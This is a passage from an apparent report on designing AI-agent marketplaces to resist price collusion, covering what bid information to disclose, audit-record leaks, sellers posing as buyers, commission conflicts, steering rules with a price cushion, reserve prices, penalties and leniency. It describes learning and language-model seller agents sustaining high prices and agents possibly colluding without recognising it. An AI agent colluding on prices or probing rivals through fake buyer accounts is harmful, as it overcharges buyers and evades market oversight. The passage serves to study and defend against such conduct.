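| Buyers | Every offer for their own order, with quality and delivery terms | Together, after bidding closes |
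| Competing sellers | Details of the order and their own results; the minimum bid to win if there are many regular bidders | Before and after each auction |
| Possible new sellers | A broad price range and the approximate number of orders | Once a quarter |
| Auditors and regulators | All bids, messages, times and account owners | Continuously |
| The operator's own sales agents | The same as any other seller | The same as any other seller |

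In a posted-price shop, rivals will see current prices too, but nobody needs to know what sellers plan to charge later. Idowu and his co-authors describe a European Commission case that ended in 2016, in which container-shipping companies agreed to stop publishing price increases they had not committed to.

The survey also suggests giving each agent a different, partly overlapping view of the market, so that sellers cannot easily check whether the others are cooperating. This approach is riskier than limiting all sellers' information equally. In the petrol market described earlier, competition weakened after one company lost access to data that its rivals still had.

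### Leaks and false buyers

The auditors' complete record would be very useful to a cartel. A single leak of old data does limited damage because sellers can't use it to detect future cheating, though an agent could use it to learn to recognize its rivals. A continuing leak is more serious because, by the earlier calculation, agents that trade every few minutes could sustain collusion even if the leak exposed only one departure in ten.

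The operator can replace names with pseudonyms in the auditors' copy and leave the key with a separate organization, which would release a name only when the auditors have grounds for suspicion. The operator can also log every search of the record and make small, harmless changes to each copy so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

Sellers may also pretend to be buyers. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, any agent could contact any other, and a seller in such a market could ask its rivals for quotes every day. The danger is smallest in procurement, where the buyer is a known organization and outsiders cannot create orders. In an open retail market, the operator could limit accounts that request many offers and rarely buy. A seller posing as a buyer could avoid the limit by buying occasionally, but each purchase at 100 would cost it 40 more than making the product itself. The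 limit should not be too strict, because it would sometimes affect honest buyers who like to compare offers.

### When the operator profits from high prices

The plan above relies on an operator that wants lower prices, but many operators earn a percentage of each sale. At a 10% commission, an operator earns 10 on an order priced at 100 and only 7 on one priced at 70. If prices fell that far, it would need about 43% more orders to earn the same amount. An operator that charges a flat fee per order gains as soon as lower prices bring in extra sales.

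The operator's choice of shopping assistant can create a similar conflict. In the model by Guo and colleagues, the platform earns commission only on the two products it hosts, but its AI can also send customers to an outside seller. The AI design that earns the platform the most can leave customers better or worse off than they would be without the AI.

Buyers who bring their own agents depend less on the operator. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested how language models choose among real offers from Amazon sellers, and suggests that agents working for users could counteract Amazon's Buy Box, the algorithm that picks a default seller. These agents would need careful instructions, because agents told to focus on fast delivery gave less weight to price.

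An operator paid by commission should not be the only judge of whether its market is competitive. Outsiders cannot tell whether it ran its screens honestly or ignored the results. Auditors who report to a regulator, or to buyers, would be a better check than a compliance team that reports to the head of sales.

### Steering buyers towards sellers that cut prices

Hiding rivals' bids does not prevent high prices that sellers can sustain without monitoring each other, such as prices they reach by following the same language model. Other tools reduce the profit from high prices, regardless of how sellers reached them.

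Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied marketplaces that direct buyers towards sellers with low prices. The simplest rule shows buyers only the cheapest few products. Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021) explain in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* that competing sellers cut their prices sharply to be seen, which usually makes up for the smaller choice. But a cartel that survives the rule cuts its prices only a little, so buyers lose variety and get little in return.

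A more elaborate rule also protects a price-cutting seller from later retaliation. Suppose the four sellers are charging 100, and B cuts its price to 99. The operator sends B all the orders and gives it a cushion of 15, so B keeps getting them unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than 15. If the others retaliate by charging 60, B can lower its price to 75 and keep every order. It then makes 15 each time, more than the 10 it made by colluding. The threat of a price war therefore no longer deters B, however much it values the future. Every other seller has the same reason to cut its price first, so the cartel collapses.

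Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on Q-learning sellers. When the sellers put a high weight on future profits, the simple rule had mixed results, while the cushion lowered prices substantially and helped buyers across a wide range of settings. They report that the cushion disrupted the sellers' ability to take turns and share the profits.

Sellers' total revenue fell in these simulations, so a platform paid by commission would earn less unless the lower prices attracted more shoppers. Assad and colleagues think lower prices could often do so, and point out that platforms that charge a flat fee can benefit directly from extra sales. The rule also favours one seller for long periods. A regulator might see this as discrimination, although the seller has earned its position by cutting prices.

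The stronger models in *Magentic Marketplace* largely ignored position in search results, so moving a low-priced seller to the top of the page may have little effect on agent buyers like these. The operator could send them a shortlist instead. Steering also reveals price cuts, because a seller that suddenly loses its place knows that a rival has undercut it. This matters less with a large enough cushion, because the other sellers can't effectively punish the one that cut its price.

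### More bidders, price ceilings and penalties

Attracting more bidders is often the best option. In Rawat's experiments, extra bidders raised revenue more reliably than any change to feedback. In the running example, going from four sellers to eight raises the weight they must put on the next round for collusion to hold, from 0.75 to 0.875. A newcomer can also change how existing sellers compete. According to a study that the survey cites, France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap brands until Free Mobile entered the market in 2012. All three then launched cheap brands to protect their market share.

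A reserve price limits how much a cartel can take. In a reverse auction, it is the most the buyer will pay. Lowering this limit from 100 to 80 halves the sellers' joint profit, though their agreement remains just as stable. If the limit is too low, for example 80 when costs have risen to 85, nobody will bid.

Penalties can also reduce collusion among learning programs. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and others in which Q-learning sellers incurred a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large. A real marketplace should be cautious about copying this rule, because it would penalize a seller that charges more for a better product but not a group of sellers that all charge the same high price.

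The survey also lists restrictions, such as removing an agent's access to messages or shared memory, and suspensions that grow longer with repeated offences. A company can easily escape all of these penalties if it can delete its agent and register a slightly different one. Penalties therefore have to apply to the owner, which is another reason for the operator to know who is behind each account.

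Leniency programmes reward the first cartel member to confess, which turns members against one another. In the European truck cartel, MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other companies paid €2.93 billion between them. A marketplace could offer similar terms to companies whose agents have made explicit agreements, since those companies can hand over the messages. Leniency may not work when an agent has learned by trial and error to keep prices high, because there may be no agreement to confess and the agent may not recognise that it is colluding.

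Banerjee (2023), as described in the survey, proposes a version that needs no confession. The operator promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. In theory, every seller then rushes to cut first, competition returns, and the operator never has to pay. But sellers could stage a price war to collect the money. The cushion gives similar protection to a seller that cuts its price, with no payment for the others to plot to share.
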